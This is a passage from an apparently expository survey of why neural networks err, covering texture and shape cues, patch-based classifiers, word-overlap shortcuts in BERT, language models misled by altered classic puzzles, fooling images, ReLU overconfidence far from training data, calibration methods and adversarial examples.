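| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT, trained on images with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Breaking up local shape reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy far more than smoothing the texture did, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape. But breaking up shape was also the stronger change. On a scale where the original image scores 1, they measured about 0.18 for shape after the 6×6 shuffle and about 0.52 for texture after smoothing. Smoothing might therefore do less damage whichever cue the network relied on. With smoothed images, the basic ResNet-50 still lost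 about 20% of its accuracy and people lost only 2%, so part of the original contrast between networks and people remains.

The two studies also distinguish texture from shape differently. A crowd of bottles counts as texture in the cue-conflict test, but each bottle has an outline, which is local shape. Both sets of results fit a network that relies on small patterns and makes little use of their overall arrangement.

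Burgert and colleagues chose their cues in advance and found that weakening them changed the networks' accuracy. But accuracy does not measure which wrong labels the networks gave, so these results cannot show that a network mislabeled a photograph as a particular class because it shared that class's texture or outline.

Many newer networks are closer to people. CLIP ViT kept almost as much of its accuracy as people did under every change, but MobileNetV3 kept only 22% of its accuracy under the 6×6 shuffle. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs.

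A familiar appearance can also mislead chat models that accept images, which the comparison did not include. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Tomer Ullman based on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. Ullman used lines that differed in length, but the models still reported an optical illusion.

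### Classifiers that see only small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that cannot use the arrangement of distant parts at all. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that process each small patch of an image separately. Each patch p yields a number e(p) for every class, its evidence for that class, and the class's logit is the average over all n patches:

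z = (e(p₁) + e(p₂) + … + e(pₙ)) / n

The order of the patches does not affect the average. With patches of 33×33 pixels, about 2% of the image, the network's five most probable labels included the correct one for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues report 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

A BagNet adds up the evidence from small patches of an image, so Brendel and Bethge could find the patches behind an error. A BagNet labelled a photograph of a cleaver "Granny Smith", a green apple, and the patches with the most evidence for the apple showed the edges of green cucumber pieces. It labelled a miniskirt "book jacket" because of prominent lettering in the picture. Fingers in front of a greenish background counted as evidence for tench, a large fish, because photographs of tench usually show someone holding up the catch.

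These explanations are exact for a BagNet, because removing a patch's evidence changes the logit by a known amount. VGG-16 also misclassified the cleaver and the miniskirt, but it does not simply sum the evidence from separate patches. One result indirectly supports extending the explanation to ordinary networks. Hiding the patches that mattered most to a BagNet lowered the confidence of VGG-16 and three other networks more than hiding patches chosen by several standard methods, even though those methods had full access to the four networks.

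Brendel and Bethge found the cucumber and the lettering by looking for the patches with the most evidence, rather than naming them in advance. Their masking results concern predictions in general, so they do not show that VGG-16 would have recognised the cleaver without the cucumber.

### High confidence from a tenth of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest part of a picture that would keep a network confident. Their method repeatedly hides the pixels that seem to affect the network's confidence least, then finds a small remaining set that keeps confidence above a threshold. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, 9.14% of the pixels were enough on average to keep confidence at 90% or more.

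These pixels were often near the image borders, away from the object. For a pizza they lay mostly on the plate and table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that the network finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image where people see nothing significant.

A picture that is nine-tenths blank does not look like any training photograph, so the blanking itself might cause the confidence. To test this, the researchers kept a selected 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 picture and trained new networks on what was left. One such network classified test pictures reduced in the same way with 92.5% accuracy, as good as a network trained and tested on full pictures. When the pixels were chosen at random, accuracy was 50%. People shown the selected 5% classified 19% of the pictures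 correctly, compared with 10% expected from guessing.

Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels carry real regularities of the data set. This argument may have a gap, because the original network's confidence in its own label determined which pixels remained, even in the test pictures. The positions of those pixels may therefore have revealed the label.

The selected pixels also depend on the network. One ResNet18 classified 94.8% of its own reduced pictures correctly, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, classified only 25.8% of them correctly. Resemblance to the training pictures cannot explain this difference, just as it cannot explain why the altered digits fooled a small network but mostly not a larger one.

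The search found the plate and the bamboo without anyone naming them beforehand. The network gave the panda picture the same label when the rest of it was hidden, so the remaining pixels were sufficient for that label. They may not have been necessary, because other parts of the picture might also have been sufficient. The evidence about errors is less direct. On CIFAR-10, networks needed fewer pixels to keep the same label for misclassified pictures than for correctly classified ones, even though they were less confident about the misclassified pictures to begin with.

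### Sentences that share their words

In natural language inference, a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, examined MNLI, a standard training set for this task. Among examples whose second sentence used only words from the first, they found 2,158 in which the first sentence implied the second and only 261 in which it did not. They predicted that networks would learn to answer "yes" whenever the words overlapped in this way.

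"The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge." Both of the longer sentences contain every word of the shorter one, so a network that relies on word overlap will answer that it follows from both.

McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 sentence pairs for a test called HANS. BERT, then one of the best language networks, scored 84% on ordinary MNLI questions and was nearly always right on HANS when word overlap gave the correct answer. It scored 0% when the two sentences merely swapped subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Crowd workers found HANS harder than MNLI, but they scored 75% when the first sentence implied the second and 77% when it did not, so difficulty alone does not explain the gap in BERT's scores.

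Word overlap is a clear case of surface similarity. Before testing, McCoy and colleagues identified this cue and predicted which wrong answer it would produce. They then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, which changed how well the cue predicted the label, and BERT did very well on new examples of the same types.

Retraining did not always remove the shortcut cleanly. In one version, the added examples included many passive sentences whose correct answer was "no" but none of the type whose answer was "yes". BERT then scored 0% on the missing type, probably because it had learned to answer "no" to passives in general. McCoy and colleagues note that BERT does well on grammatical tests that require telling subjects from objects. The network may therefore have contained the information it needed for this task without using it.

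### Familiar puzzles with a new answer

Language models' training text contains many famous puzzles along with their solutions. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 of these puzzles to make the answers obvious. In one original puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, because each meeting changes the difference between any two colours' numbers by 0 or 3, and none of the starting differences is a multiple of 3. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so they can pair off with the 15 yellow ones and all turn maroon.

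Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 93.8% of the original puzzles and 62.9% of the easier ones, while OpenAI's o3 solved 87.6% and 74.2%. To check whether the familiar wording was responsible, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the easier puzzles with the same logic in a new setting, for example by turning the chameleons into football fans. All nine models they tested did better on the rewritten versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 55% to 66%, and o3 rose from 75% to 80%, or about three puzzles. This control is the strongest evidence that the wording caused some of the errors. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models altered versions of 25 classic puzzles and also found that the models gave stock solutions that no longer fitted.

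If familiar wording makes a model more likely to give the stock answer, disguising a puzzle should lower accuracy when the stock answer is right. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) found in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* that disguising classic probability paradoxes lowered accuracy by more than 20%, although some stronger models still recognised the originals.

They also wrote a version of the Monty Hall problem with the opposite answer. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that hides no prize, and switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. In the new version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, and the contestant wants the valuable sheep. The host, who cannot tell the sheep apart, opens an unchosen door with a sheep behind it and reveals the ordinary one. The host was certain to reveal the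 ordinary sheep if the contestant had picked the valuable one, but had only a one-in-two chance of doing so if the contestant had picked the car. Staying therefore wins two times in three, but several models answered "switch".

To test newer models, Fascendini and colleagues wrote 30 riddles in two versions and registered their analysis plan in advance. In one riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket, because the last person took the basket with the egg in it. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so no trick is needed. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and counted how many it could complete almost word for word.

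| | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Originals completed from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | – |

Across nine models, 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles came from assuming a trick that the alteration had removed. The 100 human participants mostly answered the altered versions correctly, even though the questions still sounded like riddles. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed equally many riddles but differed by 51 percentage points on the altered ones, so memorization does not fully explain the errors.

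None of these models used extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Avena and colleagues found that this generally helped with counterintuitive problems, but it can also lead a model back to the familiar answer. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives an example in which Fibonacci's puzzle about breeding rabbits was changed to make the rabbits permanently infertile. A reasoning model treated them as temporarily infertile and gave the usual growth pattern, while a model without the reasoning step correctly answered that their number would stay the same.

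These puzzle studies count wrong answers but do not measure confidence. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the probabilities models gave to each answer when asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, a question that spread on social media. Driving is correct because the car has to be there, but six of seven models with downloadable weights favoured walking. In those six, the log-probability of "walk" exceeded that of "drive" by an average of 2.2 to 13.8, depending on the model. If those are the only two options, even a gap of 2.2 gives "walk" a probability of 0.90.

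Li and colleagues tested whether distance was the cue by varying it from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The six models switched to "drive" somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, and their preference changed with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is a sensible choice. The seventh model answered "drive" at every distance, but its preference followed the same curve. It answered the car wash question correctly because it only weakly favoured walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

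They then wrote 100 pairs of questions that differed by a small edit, such as substituting a lamp for a couch that is too heavy to carry. GPT-5.4 chose the more demanding option in 92% of trials when it was necessary and in 31% when it was not. The corresponding figures were 100% and 18% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 96% and 10% for people. Most of both models' errors therefore went against the obvious cue, so following that cue cannot explain them.

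## Why confidence stays high on inputs unlike the training data

If a network labels pictures by their resemblance to training pictures, its confidence should fall as a picture becomes less like any of them. Fooling images test this prediction better than errors caused by texture, background or familiar wording, because the inputs in those errors still share something obvious with the training data.

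### Evolving images that look meaningless

Nguyen and colleagues made most of their fooling images with an evolutionary algorithm, which kept one champion image for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. At each step it copied a random champion, altered the copy at random and ran it through AlexNet. The copy replaced the champion of any class for which it scored higher, and the algorithm never compared an image with a photograph.

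They encoded the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel had its own colour values, which started as random noise and changed independently. In the indirect encoding, a small network calculated each pixel's colour from its position, using functions such as sine waves that tend to produce repetition and symmetry. The indirectly encoded images reached a median confidence of 88.11% across the classes after 5,000 generations. The directly encoded images reached 21.59% after 20,000, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99% confidence.

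The low figure for direct encoding mostly reflects how long the search ran. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiment and found that about six times as many attempts per class raised AlexNet's median confidence from 25.89% to 99.91%. They also devised a simpler search that starts with a black canvas, repeatedly changes one colour value of one random pixel, and keeps each change only if confidence in a chosen class rises. After 50,000 attempts per class, the median confidence was 96.85% for AlexNet, 98.02% for ResNet-50 and 99.61% for a vision transformer. The averages for AlexNet and ResNet-50 were lower, at 75% and 80%, because confidence stayed low for some classes.

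Typically less than 4% of the canvas had changed. The training pictures closest to these images by pixel distance are probably the same few dark photographs, whatever label the network gives. Pixel resemblance therefore cannot explain the labels, let alone the network's confidence in them.

Resemblance to training images is a more plausible explanation for the patterned images, since many contain some feature of the class. But when Nguyen and colleagues erased extra copies of a repeated element, confidence often fell slightly, so the copies had raised it even though photographs rarely contain such repetition. Their preferred explanation is that a classifier divides the whole space of possible images among its labels, so the region for a label can extend far beyond the photographs with that label. An image deep inside that region can get high confidence even with no photograph nearby.

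They also tested whether the images fooled a second network with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The two networks gave the same label to about 64% of the ImageNet images, but both gave that label with at least 99% confidence to only 6% of all the images. The 6% figure is hard to interpret because some images had not reached 99% on the first network either. Still, the label seems to depend more on what the two networks had in common than the exact confidence does.

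### What happens when an input is scaled up

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that many networks become almost certain if an input is made large enough. ReLU is the common choice of σ that turns negative sums into zero. The proof runs as follows:

1. For any input, each ReLU neuron either passes on its sum or outputs zero. Inputs that switch on the same neurons form a region. Within it, the whole network reduces to z = Vx + a, where z is the list of logits, and the weights V and constants a are fixed.
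2. There are finitely many regions, and each contains the straight line between any two of its points.
3. Multiplying x by a growing number α moves it outwards along a straight line. The line cannot return to a region it has left, so it eventually stays in one region.
4. In that region, the logit for label k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the row of V for that label. The gaps between logits grow with α, and softmax turns them into a probability that approaches 1.

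Suppose an input is already in its final region, the constants are zero, and the logits are again 2, 1 and 0. Multiplying the input by five multiplies the logits by five, which raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.99. Multiplying it by ten raises the top probability to 0.99995, although neither change makes the input more like any training example.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The network must be linear within each region. Convolutional, residual and pooling layers all qualify, as does "leaky" ReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of removing them.
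- No two labels may have identical rows in V, since their logits would then grow at the same rate. Hein and colleagues consider this very unlikely in a normally trained network.
- The result holds for almost every starting input. The exceptions are inputs for which two labels tie for the fastest growth.
- Inputs must be able to grow without limit.

Ordinary images don't meet the theorem's last condition because their pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't directly explain fooling images. It also doesn't cover vision transformers, because they normalize their activations and usually use smoother functions than ReLU. In a network that used one of these functions, GELU, *Exactness at Inference* (2026) still measured outputs that grew without limit in both directions.

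Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise. The median multiplier needed for 99.9% confidence was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then moved the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, where the theorem does not guarantee high confidence. Across four training sets, at least 98.7% of these images still received more than 95% confidence.

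Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because the input only has to grow further to reach the same confidence. Combining several networks does not solve the problem either. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that, under similar assumptions, other common measures of uncertainty, including those based on groups of ReLU networks, also settle at fixed values far from the data.

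### Drift towards a constant prediction

Unscaled, unoptimised noise gives a different result. Hein and colleagues compared average confidence on ordinary test images, on smoothed noise, and on the same noise after a search changed each pixel by up to 0.3 to raise confidence.

| Training set | Test pictures | Noise | Noise altered to raise confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.000 |
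| House numbers | 0.980 | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 1.000 |

Confidence was lower on plain noise than on test pictures in every case, as the similarity account predicts, but it was still far too high for images with no correct label. The search removed this difference.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a similar decline across eight image and text datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved towards the best single prediction a network could make without using the input. For a classifier trained in the usual way, that prediction gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training data, which is 0.1 each for ten equally common labels.

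The researchers looked inside the networks to explain the drift. Each layer multiplies the incoming activations by its weights and adds constants. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this product shrank in the later layers as the researchers rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, because the activations no longer lined up with the patterns the weights respond to. The constants remained, and on their own they produced an output close to the best constant answer, meaning the best answer a network could give if it had to give the same one for every input.

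Both results can hold because they concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues keep the input's direction fixed and increase its size without limit. Kang and colleagues keep images within the normal range and change their content, which usually weakens activations in the later layers. In the example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, dividing the final activations by five instead of multiplying them lowers the top probability to 0.40, close to the 0.33 of a uniform guess.

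The drift toward the constant answer has exceptions. Adversarial digits produced larger activations than ordinary digits and moved predictions away from that answer. Speckled noise did the same in a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. The network gave higher ages as the noise increased, and Kang and colleagues suggest that it treated uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the noisy photographs produced larger activations because they resembled the training data in one respect.

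For unfamiliar photographs, overlap in the network's internal activations may matter more than extrapolation. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) note that softmax confidence alone separates familiar from unfamiliar datasets with scores of 75% to 99%, where guessing scores 50%. It failed mainly because unfamiliar pictures produced final-layer activations like those of training pictures, which can happen even when the images themselves are very different.

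### Falling confidence and faster-falling accuracy

Confidence can fall on unfamiliar inputs and still be too high if accuracy falls faster. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three recent image models with three older ones. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the recent models were underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% compared with 81.8%) but had a higher expected calibration error (0.094 compared with 0.038). On corrupted pictures, confidence rose relative to accuracy in both groups. This made the older models more overconfident, but it made the recent ones better calibrated because they had started out underconfident.

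Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary pictures from 0.094 to 0.016. But it raised the error of another recent model, EVA, by 0.018 and 0.034 on the two most severe levels of corruption. This is probably because a temperature chosen on ordinary pictures corrects for excessive caution, and the model is no longer too cautious when the pictures are badly damaged.

Average calibration can also hide errors that depend on how isolated a picture is. In *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023) imagine a network that always reports 0.7 confidence, but is right half the time on isolated pictures and 90% of the time on equally many typical ones. Its calibration error is zero because its overconfidence of 0.2 on the isolated pictures cancels its underconfidence of 0.2 on the typical ones. Of the 504 ImageNet networks they then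 examined, more than 80% were significantly less accurate on isolated pictures than on typical ones that had received similar confidence. They measured isolation by distance to the ten nearest neighbours in each network's last hidden layer, so this is evidence about internal states and not about surface similarity.

### Making confidence depend on distance

*Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) defines an uncertainty estimate as distance-aware if it always rises with distance from the training data, under a chosen measure of distance. The best-known method of this kind, SNGP, comes from *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022). SNGP limits how much the hidden layers of an ordinary network can stretch distances, so that inputs far apart tend to stay far apart inside the network. It also replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical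 model whose uncertainty grows away from its training examples. That uncertainty then shrinks the logits. A 2026 review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, reports that SNGP matches a group of separately trained networks on calibration and on detecting unfamiliar inputs, with close to the computation needed to run one network.

*Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) describes a related method that raised a score for distinguishing between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pictures from 81.0 to 90.6, with almost the same accuracy as an ordinary network. Simpler measures may add little. *ShiftGuard* (2026) combined confidence with distance from the average activations of each class and found no improvement in detecting errors. The paper suggests that the confidence score already contained much of the useful information in that distance.

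Any such method has the weaknesses of its distance measure. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that distance in a network's activations is not the same as difference from the training data. Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, propose that a network should answer "not known" when its softmax probabilities are too far from the average for the chosen class. Measuring distance between outputs in this way can catch hesitant predictions, but it can miss static that gets 99.99% for "motorcycle", because a clear photograph of a motorcycle gets almost the same probabilities.

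### Resemblance and the output rule

A model that uses only similarity to stored examples can also be confident about inputs far from them. Stretching the exemplar model's tall bowl, 7 wide and 8 high, to a height of 100 reduces its total similarity to the four stored bowls and cups from 0.438 to less than 10⁻²⁰, but raises the probability of "cup" from 0.82 to 0.90. The model calculates this probability by dividing the cups' similarity by the total, so it can be high even when both are tiny. If similarity depended on squared distance, further stretching would push the probability towards 1.

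Using the two similarity totals as logits in softmax gives 0.50 for each label, because both totals are practically zero. Hein and colleagues prove a general version of this for radial basis function networks, whose logits are

zₖ = Σᵢ aₖᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Here xᵢ is a training input, aₖᵢ is its weight for label k, and γ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. If an input is far enough from every training input, each of the K labels gets a probability close to 1/K.

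Changing the output rule can have the same effect in a ReLU network. *PRESCRIBE* (2025) restates a theorem about a method that estimates the density of training examples around an input's activations. Under mild conditions, scaling up the input makes the estimated density approach zero, whereas softmax confidence would approach 1.

High confidence on a strange input therefore does not refute the input-similarity explanation. Resemblance can explain why "cup" scores higher than "bowl", but the output rule determines whether that small advantage produces a confidence of 0.50 or 0.90. In a neural network, confidence also depends on how strongly the input activates the last layers, which comparing images does not measure. The nearly black canvases are harder to explain by resemblance, because pixel distance does not explain even their labels.

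## Small perturbations and the patterns people do not see

Errors caused by adversarial perturbations are the hardest to explain by surface similarity. A nearly black canvas at least looks different from every photograph, but an adversarial example looks just like a picture that the network classifies correctly. If resemblance determined the label, the network should label both pictures the same way.

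### Why likeness predicts the wrong label

Suppose a perturbation moves a picture x by a distance δ to x′. Its distance to any training picture t can then change by at most δ:

‖x − t‖ − δ ≤ ‖x′ − t‖ ≤ ‖x − t‖ + δ

A different training picture can become the closest one only if its distance was already within 2δ of the smallest, so pixel distance predicts the original label for x′ unless two classes were already almost tied. The exemplar model's predictions are just as stable. For example, moving the tall bowl by 0.1 in any direction cannot lower the probability of "cup" from 0.82 to less than about 0.79.

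Human judgment also predicts the original label, since that is part of the definition of an adversarial example, although some perturbations do influence people who see a picture very briefly. The network's answer changes even though nothing important has changed by both measures.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain how a tiny change can have such a large effect. Let w be the weights that lead from n inputs to one logit, and add a perturbation η to the input x. The logit becomes

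w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Suppose no input may change by more than ε. The extra term w·η is largest when every input moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, up for positive weights and down for negative ones. Each input then adds ε times the size of its weight. If the average size of a weight is m, the logit rises by

ε × m × n

With 10,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.03 per input, the logit rises by 3. In a two-label classifier, that would move a label from 1.5 behind the other to 1.5 ahead, raising its probability from 0.18 to 0.82.

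The effect grows with the number of inputs. With four times as many pixels and the same average weight, the logit could rise by 12, although no pixel would change by more than before. The changes must also be coordinated. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each input moves up or down by 0.03 at random, most of the changes cancel and the logit typically moves by about 0.03, a hundred times less than with coordinated changes.

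Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that common designs behave in nearly linear ways because this makes them easier to train. Their fast gradient sign method relies on this. It calculates the slope of the loss J with respect to each input and moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

One such step with ε = 0.1 made a CIFAR-10 network mislabel 87.15% of the test pictures and assign the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. For a truly linear classifier, the method finds the most damaging perturbation exactly. One linear classifier had a 1.6% error rate at telling handwritten 3s from 7s, which rose to 99% after a perturbation of 0.25 per pixel. The perturbation did not look related to 3s or 7s.

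Radial basis function networks, whose logits depend on distance to stored points, were much less vulnerable. This fits the calculation for the exemplar model. Training ordinary networks on perturbed pictures with the correct labels, called adversarial training, also helps. It lowered one network's error rate on perturbed MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence in the remaining errors was still 81.4%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped.

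The linear account shows how far a logit can move given the network's weights. An input-similarity explanation also needs to identify what in the training data led to those weights.

### Errors on and off the data manifold

Perturbed pictures may be unlike anything the network learned from, in a way that people overlook. Researchers call the set of images that a data source can produce its data manifold. Nobody knows exactly where this set ends for photographs, so Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, invented a task for which they could calculate the boundary. Each picture shows a curve, and the label states whether the curve crosses itself. A formula turns a list of 1,200 numbers into a curve and then into a 60×60-pixel image. The researchers could change the numbers, redraw the curve and work out the new correct label automatically.

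They trained a network on 66 million of these pictures. To measure how difficult a test picture was, they searched for the smallest change to its 1,200 numbers that would change the correct label. 6% of ordinary pictures were within 0.01875 of the true class boundary, the smallest distance they tried, compared with 53% of the pictures the network misclassified. Many of the crossings the network missed are also hard for people to spot.

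They then tried to cause errors by perturbing pixels or by changing the numbers that define the curve. The second method keeps the picture on the manifold.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 98.75% |
| Pixel perturbation | 12.86% |
| Change to the curve's numbers | 94.8% |
| Pixel perturbation, after training with noisy pictures | 92.84% |

The pixel perturbation had a Euclidean size of 0.15 and was very hard to see. It caused errors on almost any picture, including curves with large, obvious crossings. Confining the changes to the manifold removed more than 90% of these errors, and the rest tended to be on harder pictures. The comparison is not exact, because changes to pixels and to the curve's numbers have no common scale. But Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes of change to the numbers, and accuracy was 94.8% after the most damaging one.

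Adding random noise to the training images had a similar effect. The protection was weaker for larger images. At 120×120 pixels, with the perturbation scaled up to match, accuracy fell to 88.52%. Kindermans and Staats do not expect the method to scale indefinitely, and ambiguous labels are a further problem with photographs.

Surface similarity therefore explains about half of the ordinary errors on this task well, since a curve that almost crosses itself looks like one that does. It doesn't explain the adversarial errors, because a curve with an obvious crossing doesn't look like curves without one. The fact that a picture has left the manifold explains why the training pictures failed to prevent an error, but with more than two labels, it wouldn't explain why the network chose one wrong label over another.

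### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the wrong label comes from real patterns in the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

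E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after the most damaging allowed perturbation δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful, but small perturbations can reverse its agreement with the label. Suppose this agreement, y·f(x), averages 0.5. If perturbations can lower it by 0.2 on every picture, the average is still positive, at 0.3, and the feature is robust. If they can lower it by 0.8, the average becomes −0.3 and the feature points to the wrong label on average. Under the linear account, this could happen because a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels could predict the label well and still be easy to reverse.

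Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not people can see it. To test whether networks really use non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment:

1. They trained a network on correctly labelled pictures.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog.
3. They perturbed the picture slightly until the network gave it the target label.
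4. They replaced the picture's correct label with the target, so that the dog was now labelled "cat".
5. They trained a new network on these altered pictures alone.
6. They tested the new network on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

To a person, the photographs in the new training set look mislabelled. In one version, the researchers chose each target at random, so what people see in a picture was almost useless for predicting its label. In the other, they gave each class a fixed target. If "cat" is the target for dogs, every training picture labelled "cat" visibly shows a dog. A network that learned only from visible content would label real dogs as cats and get almost every test picture wrong.

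| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the new network did far better than chance even with fixed targets. It recognised real cats after training on images labelled "cat" that all looked like some other animal or vehicle.

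Part of the result with random targets has a less surprising cause. A perturbation can also shift a visible feature very slightly towards the target class, and a network may learn from that shift when nothing else visible predicts the label. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that such faint robust cues could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%. They can't explain the result with fixed targets, because the visible content of each picture strongly indicates the wrong class and a slight shift cannot reverse that.

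Eric Wallace raised a different objection, that the new network was merely copying the old one, which had learned from correct labels. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) largely accept this description but deny that it hurts their case. The new network can have a different architecture, so it must be copying features rather than weights. It would fail on real photographs if they did not contain those features.

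Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same last-hidden-layer activations in an adversarially trained network. They gave the adjusted picture the training picture's label. The resulting set should contain mainly the features that a robust network uses, and ordinary training on it produced a more robust network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. With perturbations of up to 3/255 per pixel, the network trained on the adjusted pictures was 42.2% accurate, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the originals. But at 8/255 its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Crawford and colleagues found signs that the network trained on the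 adjusted pictures had gone back to using non-robust features.

### Resemblance without visible likeness

The relabelling experiment shows that input similarity can still explain many adversarial errors. The altered picture of a dog gets the label "cat" because it shares a pattern with training pictures of cats. A network that learned this pattern from altered dogs could recognise unaltered photographs of cats, so the pattern must occur in those photographs too. It is in the pixels and predicts the label whether or not a particular network uses it.

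This explanation no longer uses "similar" in the everyday sense. Nobody can yet say how the altered dog resembles a cat, except that networks respond to both in the same way. Researchers also find the pattern by following a trained network's gradients, so the similarity is not on the surface. But the claim could have turned out to be false, whereas the match with the exact kernel of Bell and colleagues is guaranteed. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the second would have learned nothing useful from them.

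The patterns may be less strange than this suggests. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that non-robust features respond to small patterns that normally occur together with larger ones that people can interpret. A perturbation would then add the small pattern without the larger one.

Shared features could also explain why one perturbation often fools several networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target pictures they had made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture did on clean pictures after this training, the more often adversarial examples made for ResNet-50 also fooled an ordinary network of that architecture. One would expect this if the architectures differ in how readily they learn ResNet-50's non-robust features. Superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, is a competing explanation for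 transfer.

### Adversarial bugs

Some adversarial examples do not fit this explanation. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for perturbations that fool one network and no other. The usual search lowers a network's loss L for the target label t. Nakkiran's search lowers a sum instead:

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

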